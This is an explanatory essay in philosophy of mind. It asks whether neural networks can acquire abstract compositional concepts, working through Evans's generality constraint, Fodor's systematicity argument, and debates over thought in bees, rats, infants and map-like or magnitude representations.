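# Can neural networks acquire abstract compositional concepts, and would that make them thinkers?

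## What is the claim, and what do its terms mean?

Concepts are the parts that make up thoughts. Someone who thinks that birds fly uses a concept of birds and a concept of flying, and can reuse them to think that bats fly or that birds lay eggs. Many philosophers and cognitive scientists hold that thinking depends on having concepts like these. Since the 1980s, they have argued over whether artificial neural networks, the kind of computing system behind today's language models, could have them.

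In *How a minimal learning agent can infer the existence of unobserved variables* (2019), Ried, Eva and colleagues describe it as the mainstream view that using abstract, compositional concepts is both necessary and sufficient for "genuine thought". They add that, if this view is right, a system deserves the name "artificial intelligence" only if it can work with abstract conceptual representations of its surroundings. They tried to build a system that could do this, a small learning agent that is not a neural network.

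The claim is that abstract compositional concepts are both necessary for thought (nothing thinks without them) and sufficient for it (anything that has them thinks). Either part could be true while the other is false. Thought might require these concepts, as fire requires oxygen, without the concepts alone being enough to make something a thinker. Or having them might guarantee thought, while infants or animals might think in some other way.

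What we can conclude about a machine depends on whether abstract compositional concepts are necessary for thinking, sufficient for it, or both. If they are necessary but not sufficient, a network without them does not think, but a network with them may or may not. If they are sufficient but not necessary, finding them in a network shows that it thinks, but failing to find them leaves the question open.

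Ried and colleagues cite Gareth Evans, José Luis Bermúdez and Peter Carruthers for the whole claim, but each of the three defends a different claim, often a weaker one. In *The Varieties of Reference* (1982), Evans proposed the generality constraint, the condition that anyone who can think that a is F can also think that a is G, for every property G they have a conception of. Clapp and Duhau, in *Varieties of the generality constraint*, point out that Evans offered this as a constraint on theories of human thought. Later writers, including Carruthers, turned it into a test of which creatures have conceptual thought. Evans also conceded that it might be "an ideal, to which our actual system of thoughts only approximately conforms".

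Bermúdez is an odd authority for the necessary half. In *Thinking without Words* (2003), he defends the view that some animals and infants without language really think. Butterfill (2004), in *Review of Thinking without Words by Jose Luis Bermudez*, explains that by this he means their decisions involve structured representations and reasoning about the consequences of actions. But Aguilera (2010), in *Animales sin lenguaje en el espacio de los conceptos*, reads him as describing this animal thought in nonconceptual terms, because he takes conceptual thought to require language. On that reading, Bermúdez accepts thought without concepts, which the necessary half rules out.

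Carruthers comes closer. In *Invertebrate concepts confront the generality constraint (and win)* (2009), he treats concepts as the building blocks of thought, so a creature that has concepts must be able to think. This makes the sufficient half true almost by definition, but less useful, since nobody could first establish that a creature has concepts and then infer that it thinks. His version of the necessary half is mild. In *Invertebrate Minds*, he requires only that a creature's concepts recombine with some of its others, and expressly denies that they must all do so. He also requires distinct beliefs and desires that guide action because of how they are structured. He disagrees with Bermúdez, too, about what thinking takes. In a review of *Thinking without Words*, he objects that a bird choosing between two food stores on its mental map makes a genuine decision, even if it never represents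 its own flight as the cause of getting fed.

The two-sided claim is therefore a simplification of a divided literature, and each half needs its own defence.

### The vocabulary

"Concept" has several uses, and the claim makes sense on only some of them. In cognitive science, a concept is usually taken to be a mental representation. Shea (2024), in *Concepts*, compares concepts to words on a page because both are physical things that refer to other things, though concepts are in the brain. Other philosophers, including Evans, take concepts to be abilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Concepts* (2005) gives the example of the concept of a cat, which on this view might be the ability to tell cats from other things and to draw certain inferences about them.

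Psychologists often use "concept" to mean a body of information about a category, such as a prototype, the set of features its members typically have. Prototypes don't combine well. In Shea's example, the typical pet resembles a dog or a cat and the typical fish a salmon or a trout, but the typical pet fish is more like a goldfish, which no simple blend of the first two prototypes yields. Anyone who identifies concepts with prototypes will therefore have trouble calling concepts compositional. The reference of "pet fish" does follow from its parts, since the phrase plausibly covers whatever is both a pet and a fish. Shea uses "concept" for the representation and "conception" for the information that goes with it.

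Here, a concept is a reusable ability or mental representation that picks out a thing, a property or a relation and serves as a part of thoughts. The choice between "ability" and "representation" affects what counts as evidence. Careful tests of behaviour bear directly on an ability, but researchers have to look inside the system to find a representation. Critics of the ability view argue that the best account of any such ability will appeal to representations. If they are right, both kinds of evidence matter on either definition.

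An abstract concept, as the term is used here, is one that does not depend on a single perceptual appearance, stimulus or response. It need not be about anything intangible, such as justice or the number seven. Ried and colleagues give the example of a driver at a traffic light who sees a particular shade of green under a particular light, ignores those details and labels it "green". The driver can also apply the concept to a pear, without responding by driving. Sameness is a harder case, and researchers have tested whether animals can learn it. Two identical squares are the same as each other, and so are two identical tones, but the two pairs have no look or sound in common.

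A system of representations is compositional if the meaning of each complex representation depends only on the meanings of its parts and how they fit together. "Ann loves Bill" and "Bill loves Ann" have the same parts in a different arrangement, and anyone who knows the parts and the pattern can work out what both mean. Compositional concepts are concepts that belong to such a system. In another example from Ried and colleagues, a creature that could think of red only within the thought of a big red car would have no separate concept of red to use in other thoughts.

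Two further terms describe what thinkers can do. Systematicity means that anyone who can think or understand one thing can also think or understand its rearrangements, so whoever can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John. The philosopher Jerry Fodor, who made the idea famous, noted that such a person may still be unable to think that Peter loves Mary if they have no way of thinking about Peter. Productivity is the ability to form an unlimited number of new thoughts from a limited stock of parts. Someone who can think of Ann's mother can also think of Ann's mother's mother, and so on, limited only by patience and memory.

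The standard explanation of systematicity and productivity is that thought is compositional. Researchers can sample both abilities by testing what a person or a machine does with new combinations. Compositionality is a hypothesis about what produces the results, and a rival hypothesis might also account for them.

### Two ways to store "Ann loves Bill"

A classical, or symbolic, system stores the thought that Ann loves Bill as a structured record, something like LOVES(ANN, BILL), where the first place belongs to the one who loves and the second to the one loved. The record contains the symbols for Ann, Bill and loving, as a sentence contains its words. The system's rules apply to records according to their form, so a rule that derives HAS-HEARD-OF(x, y) from LOVES(x, y) works for Ann and Bill, for Bill and Ann, and for any two people added later. Variable binding is the temporary linking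 of a role, such as "the one who loves", to whatever fills it, and a classical system has it from the start. According to the language of thought hypothesis, which Fodor set out in 1975, human thinking is the processing of sentence-like mental symbols of this kind.

A neural network consists of many simple units, each with a level of activity, and of connections between them, each with a strength, or weight. Both are just numbers. A unit multiplies each incoming activity by the weight of its connection, adds up the products and applies a fixed function f to the sum. If the inputs are x₁ to xₙ and the weights w₁ to wₙ, the unit's own activity is

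y = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ),

and the unit passes that number on to others.

Such a system normally represents Ann as a pattern across many units. In a toy network with four units, Ann might be the pattern (1, 0, 1, 0), Bill (0, 1, 1, 0) and loving (0, 0, 0, 1). The third unit is active for both Ann and Bill, so by itself it stands for neither. Representations spread over units that also serve other representations are called "distributed". If the network represents the thought that Ann loves Bill by adding the three patterns, the sum is (1, 1, 2, 1), which is also the sum for the thought that Bill loves Ann. To distinguish the two thoughts, the network needs some form of variable binding. It might reserve one group of units for the lover and another for the loved, or change Ann's pattern according to her role. A large part of the dispute about neural networks is whether they can acquire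 a general way of doing this that works for any filler.

These patterns last only while the network is processing an input. The network stores what it has learned in its weights. If it answers "Bill" when someone asks whom Ann loves, the fact is stored in the connections that lead from that question to that answer, many of which also help produce other answers. The network need not have a separate entry for Ann, Bill and love.

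Connectionism is the view that minds work like neural networks. Its best-known critics, Fodor and Pylyshyn, agreed in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* that both connectionist and classical systems have representations. They claimed the major difference is that only classical theories posit a language of thought, in which complex representations are built from simpler ones.

A network gets its weights from training rather than from a programmer. A loss function measures how badly the network does at a task, and an algorithm repeatedly makes small adjustments to the weights to reduce the loss over many examples. Millière and Buckner explain in *The Philosophy of Language Models* (2026) that a language model's task is to predict the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. Given "To be or not to", a well-trained model assigns a high probability to "be". Chatbots then go through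 further training on sample conversations and on people's rankings of their answers.

Nearly all large language models are transformers. A transformer turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers that is also a pattern of activity, and revises the vectors in a series of layers. In each layer, a mechanism called attention updates every vector with a weighted mixture of information from other tokens, giving the most weight to those most relevant in context. In "The student chose the class because it was easy", the vector for "it" can take in information from "class". Each layer has several attention heads that work in parallel and can track different relations, such as which verb goes with which subject. Later layers start from vectors that already carry some of the context. A transformer therefore has the means to mark Bill, in "Ann loves Bill", as the one loved, but training may not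 produce a network that does so reliably.

### Three separate questions

Whether a neural network can have abstract compositional concepts depends on what this kind of system allows. People have tried to answer the question from the design alone, which works for some limits. Complexity theorists have proved, for example, that certain transformers, under certain constraints, cannot perform certain computations. Other arguments from design are weaker. Millière and Buckner warn against the "redescription fallacy", the inference that a model trained to predict tokens can do nothing else. The training objective explains how the network got its weights, but we have to study the trained network to find out what it computes.

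Whether any current network has such concepts is an empirical question. Researchers test for compositional generalisation, the correct handling of new combinations of familiar parts. The most informative test cases are out of distribution, meaning they differ systematically from the training cases, so memorising close matches will not help. Researchers also use causal interventions, changing a network's internal activity to see whether its output changes as their hypothesis predicts. One clear success would show that networks can have these concepts, but a failure would be much weaker evidence that they cannot, since a network with a different design or training might do better.

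Even successful experiments on recombination cannot settle whether a network with abstract compositional concepts would be thinking, because that depends on whether having such concepts is sufficient for thought. Someone who follows Carruthers will also want to find beliefs and desires, each with its own part in guiding action. The philosopher Elisabeth Camp stresses stimulus-independence, the ability to think of something without being prompted by a direct encounter with it. Anyone who denies that abstract compositional concepts are necessary for thought can consistently say that a network thinks without them.

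## When does a thinker count as having a concept?

Testing whether an animal or a network has concepts requires a standard for having one. The best-known standard is Evans's generality constraint. Philosophers have since produced versions of it so different that the same creature can meet one and fail another.

Evans wrote that anyone who can think that a is F must also have "the conceptual resources for entertaining the thought that a is G", for any property G they have a conception of. This wording varies only the predicate, but Clapp and Duhau show that Evans meant the subject to vary too. He pictured a thought as "lying at the intersection of two series of thoughts". One series keeps the subject and varies the predicate (a is F, a is G, a is H), and the other keeps the predicate and varies the subject (a is F, b is F, c is F).

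A small grid makes the picture concrete. Dora knows three people and three things that might be true of them.

| | is tall | is asleep | is hungry |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Ann** | Ann is tall | Ann is asleep | Ann is hungry |
| **Bill** | Bill is tall | Bill is asleep | Bill is hungry |
| **Carl** | Carl is tall | Carl is asleep | Carl is hungry |

The thought that Ann is asleep is in the middle column of Ann's row. If Dora can think it and has the other concepts in the grid, Evans's constraint requires that she be able to think all nine thoughts.

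Suppose a thinker can have only four thoughts. Whether she meets Evans's constraint depends on which four they are. If she can think that Ann is tall, that Ann is asleep, that Bill is tall and that Bill is asleep, she can combine her four concepts in every possible way. She meets the constraint even if she has never heard of Carl and has no concept of hunger, because Evans required combinations only with concepts the thinker has.

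Now suppose Dora's four thoughts are that Ann is tall, that Ann is asleep, that Bill is asleep and that Carl is hungry. All six concepts seem to appear, but the thought about Carl shares nothing with the others. Dora may have one undivided response to Carl's being hungry, as a smoke alarm responds to smoke in the kitchen without having separate parts that stand for smoke and for the kitchen.

There are also cases in between. Dora might be able to think that Ann, Bill and Carl are each hungry, and that Ann is tall, but be unable to think of Bill or Carl except as hungry. *Undetachable Concepts in Non-Human Animals* (2018) calls thoughts like her thought about Carl "semi-structured". She can apply her concept of hunger to other people, but she can use her concept of Carl only in combination with hunger. The paper counts both as concepts, though it accepts "proto-concept" as an alternative name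 for the second.

When a thinker can't form a particular thought, we can't tell why from the constraint alone. If Dora can't think that Ann is hungry, perhaps she has no concept of hunger, or perhaps she never really thought that Ann was tall. Someone defending the constraint could always say that she lacks one of the concepts. To test the constraint, we need separate evidence that she has them.

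### Why should thoughts recombine?

Evans bases the constraint on his view of what thoughts are. According to the London Review of Books' *A Technical Philosopher*, he held that thoughts are exercises of structured abilities, and that thinking that a is F involves one ability to think of a and another to think of F. Evans also held that to think that Carl is asleep, Dora must know what it would be for this to be true. That knowledge consists of knowing which thing Carl is and knowing what it is for something to be asleep. Neither part is specific to this thought, so she can use each in other thoughts.

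To explain what it takes to know which thing one is thinking about, Evans proposed that every object has a "fundamental ground of difference", which distinguishes it from all other things. Sainsbury (2025) gives two of Evans's examples. The number three is distinguished by being the third number in the series, and a statue is distinguished at a given time by its position and by being a statue.

In *The Structure of Thoughts*, Lievers objects that Evans's explanation requires more sophistication from ordinary thinkers than the ability it is supposed to explain. He draws on the philosopher John Campbell, who argues that we can single out an object by attending to it, without first knowing what kind of thing it is. A driver who sees a dark shape on the road can think that it is moving before having any idea what it is.

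Christopher Peacocke offered another argument in 1992, which makes no use of fundamental differences. It starts from the premise that having a concept means knowing what it is for something to be its "semantic value", the thing or property that the concept contributes to the truth or falsity of a thought. Suppose Dora can think that Ann is asleep and also has a concept of Carl. Peacocke's argument then goes like this:

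1. Because she has the concept of being asleep, she knows what it is for any object whatever to be asleep.
2. Because she has a concept of Carl, she knows what it is for an object to be Carl.
3. Because she can think that Ann is asleep, she understands what it is to combine a subject with a predicate: the thought is true if the thing has the property.
4. She therefore knows everything she needs in order to know what it would be for Carl to be asleep.

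The argument also works for thoughts about numbers or moments in time. Lievers thinks this generality has a drawback, because Peacocke never explains how anyone comes to know what it is for something to be a concept's semantic value. The argument may also be circular. Its first step is the premise that nobody has the concept of being asleep unless they know what it would be for any object at all to be asleep, and someone who doubts that concepts are this general will doubt that premise.

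Lievers himself starts from perception. When we attend to an object, we bind the colour, shape and movement at one place into a single thing, and only then judge that it has some property. On his account, thoughts have a subject and a predicate because the world contains things that have properties. This may explain why thoughts have parts, but it doesn't show that someone who can judge that a thing is moving must also be able to judge that it is hungry, expensive or prime.

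*The generality of particular thought* rejects two arguments for the strong constraint and offers a new argument for a weaker version, which requires only that the thinker can combine a concept with "some reasonable range" of others.

### Three choices

Clapp and Duhau treat Evans's formulation as a template. Anyone who uses it has to decide what "able" means, what "entertaining" a thought involves, and which and how many substitutions the thinker must manage. Strict answers to all three produce a condition that hardly anyone could meet, while lenient answers to all three produce one that almost anything meets, so meeting it tells us very little.

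**Ability.** Nobody has had most of the thoughts they are able to have. Saying that Dora is able to think that Carl is asleep means that she would think it under certain conditions, which might be quite unlike her actual ones. A speaker's knowledge of grammar may cover a sentence with sixty clauses nested inside one another, even though no one can follow such a sentence. Linguists who follow Noam Chomsky call this knowledge competence, and distinguish it from performance, which also depends on memory and attention. Fodor and Pylyshyn mean competence when they call people's abilities systematic. Carruthers sets out a strong version, which he goes on to reject, that uses a still more permissive sense of ability. It requires only that it be "metaphysically possible" for the creature to think the new thought, meaning possible in the widest sense. Camp's proposal is stricter, since she requires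 stimulus-independence.

The choice matters most when a mind seems to lack any way of combining two concepts. *Concepts and the Modularity of Thought* (2010) considers the theory that the mind consists largely of specialised systems, or modules. It argues that minds built as Carruthers and Dan Sperber describe could not recombine concepts freely and so could not have conceptual thought at all. If one module handles thoughts about people, another handles thoughts about places, and nothing connects them, extra memory won't help the mind combine the two. A tester who sees a combination fail therefore needs to know whether the system ran out of resources or had no way to combine those concepts in the first place.

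**Entertaining.** On the least demanding reading, Dora entertains a thought if she recognises that it is well formed. A more demanding reading also requires her to recognise that it is the kind of thing that can be true or false. Evans went further and required her to know what it would be for the thought to be true, but, as Sainsbury points out, he confessed that he was "quite unable to give a general account of this notion". A verificationist could say that knowing this means knowing how to verify the thought, but Evans was not a verificationist.

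On Evans's reading, people may fail the constraint. Clapp and Duhau illustrate this with an example adapted from John Searle. We know roughly what would make "Obama passed the health care bill" true. "The health care bill passed Obama" is also grammatical, but without some special context we have no idea what would make it true.

The philosopher Charles Travis argued in 1994 that if entertaining a thought requires grasping the truth conditions of its substitutions, ordinary people don't entertain many of the thoughts we credit them with. His examples suggest why people might not grasp these conditions even for simple combinations of concepts. In one, which Hansen says has its own literature, someone paints the leaves of a Japanese maple green. She is right if she says the leaves are green while admiring the result, but wrong if she says so to a botanist who wants green leaves to study. If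 Travis is right, someone can know what leaves are and what green is without knowing what it would take for these leaves to be green. That would undermine Peacocke's third step, since understanding how subjects and predicates combine would not be enough to determine when the resulting thought is true.

A defender of Evans can reply that the same words express different thoughts. The owner of the tree has one thought about the colour of a surface and another about the natural colour of a leaf. But then she needs two concepts of green where we assumed one, and similar examples would call for more. At the least, Travis's case makes it risky to infer that someone grasps a thought from their acceptance of the sentence.

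**Substitution.** No version requires Dora to think "Ann Bill asleep", which isn't a thought, but philosophers disagree about which other combinations count. That question is tied to how many combinations to require, because someone who requires all of them has a strong reason to exclude the awkward ones, and someone who requires only a few doesn't.

### Can anyone think that Caesar is prime?

"Caesar is prime" is a grammatical sentence, but being prime seems the wrong sort of property for a Roman general to have or lack. Gilbert Ryle called such sentences category mistakes; one of his examples was "Saturday is in bed". Evans excluded them with a proviso about "the categorical appropriateness of the predicates to the subjects". Under this proviso, someone who can think that two is prime need not be able to think that Caesar is prime.

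Camp argued in 2004 for dropping the proviso. Category mistakes often have consequences we can work out. For example, if Caesar is prime, then someone who crossed the Rubicon is prime. Hearers use such consequences to interpret metaphors, such as Macbeth's "Life's but a walking shadow". Camp found no good reason to deny that a sentence with such consequences has truth conditions, so she concluded that competent thinkers can, and ought to be able to, grasp the thought it expresses.

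The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Category Mistakes* reports that most linguists still seem to regard category mistakes, such as "Caesar is prime", as grammatical but meaningless. If they are, there is no thought that Caesar is prime, and nobody falls short by being unable to think it. The view fits our sense that such sentences are nonsense, but it has trouble with sentences whose subject depends on context. "The thing I am thinking about is green" is meaningful when the speaker is thinking about a pen, and it is still meaningful when the speaker is thinking about the number two. A theory of meaning that works for "The desk is green" and "Two is prime" will also tend to give a meaning to "Two is green", unless it has a special rule against this.

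Metaphor also poses a difficulty for the view that category mistakes are meaningless. Camp points out that many metaphors, such as "Anchorage is a cold city" said of its people, also make sense literally. Defenders of the view must either explain these metaphors without using their literal meaning, or give one account of metaphor for category mistakes and another for the rest.

Compositionality does not settle the matter, because any sentence that has a meaning may get it from the meanings of its parts even if some grammatical combinations have no meaning. One could also hold that "Caesar is prime" expresses a thought that is neither true nor false. Then there is a thought for Dora to entertain, but it's unclear how she could know what it would be for that thought to be true, and Evans held that entertaining a thought requires this knowledge.

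The arguments from context and metaphor seem stronger than the feeling that category mistakes are nonsense, though those arguments concern sentences more directly than thoughts. The proviso also creates a practical problem, because a defender of the constraint can explain away any failure to combine two concepts by calling the combination a category mistake. Clapp and Duhau raise a version of this worry about Fodor, who could not use category restrictions to protect systematicity without first defining them independently of systematicity. Anyone running a test can avoid the problem by deciding in advance which combinations count.

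### How much recombination is enough?

Evans thought his constraint might be only an ideal, even with the proviso, but he never made clear why. Clapp and Duhau find it plausible that he would credit people with a thought even if they could make only some of the substitutions. If so, we need to know how many substitutions people can fail to make and still count as having the thought.

Carruthers holds that a creature can have concepts even if it can't combine them in most of the possible ways. To count as thinking that a is F, it only needs to be able to think also that something else is F and that a has some other property. He argues that this ability gives us good reason to believe that the creature's thoughts have parts and that those parts affect what it does.

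Carruthers agrees that human beings can combine any concept with any other, but attributes this to a separate capacity for creative supposition. A child supposes that a banana is a telephone, pretends to dial and talks as if Grandma has answered. Adults suppose they will take one course of action or another and work out what would follow. Supposing is useful only to a creature that can already form beliefs, draw inferences and make plans. He concludes that this capacity was a late addition to existing minds, so it can't be what makes a creature a thinker. In his 2009 chapter, he describes distinctively human thinking as containing "mere faux-thoughts" compared with the thinking we share with other animals.

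Carruthers's condition is much easier to meet than Evans's. Dora can think that Ann is tall, that Ann is asleep, that Bill is asleep and that Carl is hungry. Of these, only the thought that Ann is asleep passes, because she can also think that Ann is tall and that Bill is asleep. For the whole grid to pass, she needs at least two thoughts in every row and every column, which means at least six of the nine possible thoughts. The gap between the two conditions widens as the grid grows. With a hundred subjects and a hundred predicates, Evans's condition requires all 10,000 thoughts, while Carruthers's can be met with 200.

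Carruthers makes a good case for his version as a test of whether thoughts have parts, but it is less convincing as a test for abstract concepts. A creature that could think of only two individuals as hungry might pass, though its concept of hunger would apply to very little. The "reasonable range" in *The generality of particular thought* is closer to what most people mean by a general concept, but someone still has to decide which range is reasonable.

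### Abilities and symbols

Evans and Fodor both held that thoughts recombine. Evans set this in advance as a condition on theories of thought, while Fodor treated it as an observed fact about minds and proposed a language of thought, made up of mental symbols, to explain it. Evans rejected such symbols, but the condition is compatible with both views.

Suppose two calculators can each add any pair of whole numbers from 0 to 99. One applies rules to the digits, and the other looks up the answer in a table with 10,000 entries. They always give the same answers, so we can't tell them apart by their answers alone. Evans would not have accepted a table of thoughts, because he required a single ability to think about Ann that Dora uses in every thought about her. His condition therefore requires more than filling in the grid, but it doesn't require a symbol for Ann in Dora's head.

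Clapp and Duhau find a gap in Fodor's argument from systematicity to compositional symbols. Fodor wants to conclude that what would make a thought true depends on its parts, so he needs systematicity to mean that anyone who knows what would make one thought true also knows what would make its rearrangements true. His examples don't show this. Readers can see that "Mary loves John" is as well formed as "John loves Mary", but they don't know who this John and Mary are, so they don't know what would make either sentence true.

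### What would an experimenter have to show?

Someone testing the full constraint can't try every combination, so they have to draw an unbiased sample from a list fixed beforehand. They also need independent evidence that the system has each concept on the list. Evans requires more than accepting a new sentence as well formed, so the experimenter might show the system several scenes and see whether it can pick out the one that would make the thought true. On Camp's version, the list also includes category mistakes. There may be no scene that would make these true, so it would make more sense to test whether the system can draw the right consequences from them.

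An experimenter could test whether the system uses the same ability each time, as Evans required, by teaching it a new predicate with Ann as the only example, then checking whether it can apply that predicate to Bill and Carl without more teaching. A system that stores each combination separately would have to learn each one. Fodor's claim about symbols also needs evidence from inside the system, since other mechanisms might produce the same behaviour.

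Carruthers's version requires fewer combinations, but the parts of each thought must affect what the creature does. In his example, a gardener who believes that it will rain here today may decide not to water the new plants, but would probably decide differently if the rain were expected somewhere else or next week. Similarly, an experimenter can change one part of what an animal or a machine has learned and check whether its choices change to match.

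*Undetachable Concepts in Non-Human Animals* suggests how to recognise a creature that can't separate one concept from another. If it can think of Carl only as hungry, it will still treat him as hungry after watching him eat a large meal, and won't be able to doubt that he is hungry or imagine him full.

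## Can there be thought without concepts that combine freely?

A single creature that thinks without freely combining concepts would refute the claim that thinking requires them. Philosophers have proposed bees, rats, apes and infants as counterexamples, along with some of the thinking that human adults do. Donald Davidson would have rejected the animals and infants, because he held that nothing can think without a language. If he was right, every thinker also has whatever ability to recombine concepts comes with having a language.

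### Does thought need language?

Davidson's argument is about propositional attitudes, such as believing, wanting or fearing that something is so. Roskies, in *Davidson on Believers*, sets out its main version in three steps:

1. Anything that has propositional attitudes has beliefs.
2. Anything that has beliefs has the concept of belief.
3. Anything that has the concept of belief has language.

Davidson concluded that a creature without language has no beliefs, desires or fears. Most of the dispute is about the second step, that a believer must understand that beliefs can be false. Davidson took surprise as the sign of this understanding. On his account, a man who expects a coin in his pocket and finds none is surprised because he realises that his belief was wrong. For the third step, Davidson argued that we get the idea of an objective world by communicating with someone else about the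 same things.

Roskies replies that no single meaning of "the concept of belief" makes both steps true. In developmental psychology, having the concept means understanding that someone else can believe something false. Most researchers think children understand this at about four, yet two- and three-year-olds plainly have beliefs and talk about them. Some experiments suggest that infants understand false belief before they can speak, but if they do, the concept doesn't require language.

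Davidson probably meant something less demanding, an understanding that the world may differ from how one takes it to be. Infants who can't yet talk seem to have that understanding, because they seem surprised. Karen Wynn showed five-month-olds a toy going behind a screen, followed by a second toy. When she lowered the screen, they looked longer if only one toy was there.

Someone could defend Davidson by saying that the infants merely noticed a mismatch, without realising that they had believed something false. That may be so, but if a creature can notice a mismatch without thinking about its own beliefs, we need another reason to accept that all believers have the concept of belief.

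Davidson also doubted that an animal's thoughts have definite contents. When a dog barks up a maple after a cat, does it think that the cat went up the maple, or just up the tree? Carruthers, in *On being Simple Minded*, answers that we can describe a thought from outside even when we can't share it. An ape fishing for termites may have no concept quite like ours, but we can still say of those termites that she believes they are in the mound and wants to eat them. *Animals, thoughts and concepts* takes a middle position. It rejects Davidson's argument from the concept of belief, but accepts that his other arguments show something about how far thought depends on language. It holds that animals can still have simple thoughts.

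### Bermúdez's limited thinkers

José Luis Bermúdez uses "success semantics" to explain what such simple, wordless thoughts could be about. On this theory, a belief's content is whatever would have to be true for the desires associated with it to be satisfied. A bird that wants seeds and flies to a stump believes that there are seeds at the stump, since that would make the flight succeed. As Butterfill points out, Bermúdez accepts that this theory is probably wrong about human thoughts. Bermúdez also proposes a simpler form of negation for wordless thought. An ape may have no general "not" that it can attach to any thought, but it may have "protonegation", which applies to a predicate and lets the ape think of a place as empty.

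Experiments on rats support the idea that some animals reason about the effects of their actions. Anthony Dickinson and colleagues trained rats to perform different actions for different foods, then made them ill after they had eaten one of the foods. The rats later stopped performing the action that had produced that food, even though the experimenters were no longer delivering food. They stopped only if they had come across the food again after the illness, so it seems they needed to learn that they no longer liked it. A fixed habit would not depend on what the rat had learned about the food.

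Bermúdez (2007), in *The Limits of Thinking Without Words*, argues that a thinker can make a thought the object of further thought only by putting it into a sentence of a public language. *In defense of wordless thoughts about thoughts* objects that, on one reading, this argument would also rule out the simple conditional reasoning that Bermúdez allows animals. *Bermúdez's view on inner speech* objects that inner speech can't do what his argument requires of it. Even if Bermúdez is right, his claim is only about which thoughts need language. On his view, a creature without a public language can still have reasons, though it can't reflect on them.

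### The bee and the wasp

Carruthers goes further and argues that honeybees think in the full sense, with beliefs and desires whose parts affect what the bees do. He contrasts them with the Australian digger wasp, which builds a tower over her burrow and hangs a bell from it to keep out a smaller parasitic wasp. She makes the tower three times as long as her body, and if earth gradually buries it while she is building, she keeps adding to it. Once she has started the bell, she no longer notices the rising earth, and the bell may end up half on the ground and useless. If someone drills a small hole in the neck of the tower, she builds a second tower and bell on top of the hole instead of patching it.

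Carruthers explains all this with a chain of innate routines, each guided by perception and ending when a simple condition is met. The wasp measures with her body, but she can use the measurement only to decide when to stop building.

Honeybees use what they know for more than one purpose. A forager that has found nectar dances in the hive, and the angle of her dance gives the direction relative to the sun, while the number of waggles gives the distance. The same information serves for the flight out and the flight home. Carruthers describes the two flights as two practical inferences:

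| | Flying out | Flying home |
|---|---|---|
| **First belief** | Nectar is 200 metres north of the hive | Nectar is 200 metres north of the hive |
| **Second belief** | I am at the hive | I am at the nectar |
| **Desire** | Nectar | The hive |
| **Action** | Fly 200 metres north | Fly 200 metres south |

The first belief stays the same when the bee reverses its flight, so it can't just be a command to fly north. Carruthers finds it wildly implausible that a separate mechanism produces each kind of flight, since bees would need at least five, each repeating much the same calculation of distance and direction.

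A harder objection is that the bee's belief may not represent nectar at all. The dance indicates only direction and distance, and the watching bees learn what the food is by tasting it. The taste may simply trigger a routine for flying where the dance indicates. Carruthers replies that bees don't dance even for rich nectar if it is too far away, and that watching bees ignore dances for distant sources, so bees must combine what is there with how far away it is. He is right that they must combine the two, but they could do so by weighing sweetness against distance to get a single score. He has good evidence that bees keep information and goals separate, but weaker evidence that their beliefs are put together like sentences.

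Bees also seem to leave many combinations unused. Scouts looking for a new home learn where each possible cavity lies in relation to the colony, but Carruthers doubts that any bee ever thinks that one cavity is 200 metres north of another. He replies that bees could still be able to have this thought, just as most people could think that mountains are harder to eat than rocks but never have. The comparison works if bees have a mental map from which they could read off the distance between two cavities. It works less well if they store only routes to and from the hive, because a person who hears the remark about mountains can think it at once, while the bee has no way of reaching the thought about the cavities. Carruthers accepts this possibility, but he attributes it to the bee's weak powers of inference and thinks the structure of its beliefs is unaffected.

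Aguilera Dreyse (2011), in *Do honeybees have concepts?*, argues that bees have no concepts, at least if their minds consist of separate modules, as Carruthers believes. Bees find their way by gravity and smell inside the hive, and by vision and the sun outside it. Each module must represent the hive, but the two representations differ in format and in their role in inference. Aguilera Dreyse holds that a concept's identity depends on both of these as well as on what it refers to, so nothing would make the bee's two representations one concept. People may be able to unite such representations through a public language, which bees lack.

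His second argument is that bees fail the generality constraint. In a made-up example, a bee's outdoor module can represent green and yellow but not red, while its flower module can represent all three. The bee can think that a flower is red and that the hive is green, but not that the hive is red. Carruthers can accept this because he requires only some recombination. Aguilera Dreyse objects that a module with a few combinations wired in from birth would meet that requirement, even if it could never use its concepts in a new way. He adds that when the bee thinks of a yellow flower and a yellow hive, it exercises two separate abilities, one in each module, whereas Evans required a single ability.

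The second objection is stronger, but it depends on how the bee's mind is divided, and the example's division is imaginary. Some evidence suggests that insects can carry information from one sense to another. In an experiment by Solvi and colleagues, bumblebees recognised by sight objects they had previously encountered only in the dark. This makes completely sealed modules less likely, though it doesn't show that a honeybee has a single concept of its hive. Aguilera Dreyse allows that his arguments might not apply to a less strictly modular account.

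### Thinking in maps and magnitudes

Bees may not store sentence-like beliefs. Randolf Menzel and colleagues released bees at random points much further from the nest than the bees had ever foraged, and they still flew home quickly. The researchers concluded that the bees had either something like a map or a set of landmarks, each linked to a route home.

Elisabeth Camp argued in 2007 that a creature could do much of its thinking in maps. A mapmaker who can put the hive north of the lake can also put the lake north of the hive, and she can recombine the other markers in the same way. What the map represents depends on what the markers stand for and where they are, so a map is compositional, and within its subject matter it can be fully systematic.

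A map's limits come from using space to represent space. An ordinary map can show that the hive is north of the lake, but not that the hive is older than the lake or that Ann trusts Bill, because position on the page can only stand for position in the world. It also can't show that the nectar is either by the lake or in the wood without an added symbol for "or", since each marker has to go somewhere in particular. Quilty-Dunn, Porot and Mandelbaum point out in *The Best Game in Town* that moving a marker changes its relation to everything else on the map. A sentence, by contrast, can say that the hive is north of the lake without saying where it is relative to the wood.

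Approximate magnitudes recombine even less freely. People and many animals can estimate how many things there are without counting. Whether they can tell two numbers apart depends on the ratio between them, so 10 and 20 are easy to distinguish, but 110 and 120 are hard. Jacob Beck argued in 2012 that such estimates break the generality constraint.

For example, an idealised pigeon might be able to tell two numbers of pecks apart only if the larger is at least a fifth greater than the smaller. It could represent 40 as fewer than 50, and 38 as fewer than 48. It could therefore represent all four numbers and the relation "fewer than", but it couldn't represent 38 as fewer than 40, or 48 as fewer than 50.

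The pigeon can tell 46 from 38 but not from 40, so it doesn't treat 38 and 40 alike. This counts against a defender of the constraint who says that no combination is missing because the pigeon doesn't really represent 38 and 40 as different numbers. Beck traces the failure to the structure of the representations, in which nearby numbers overlap. More memory wouldn't change that overlap, though it would cure a person's trouble with very long sentences.

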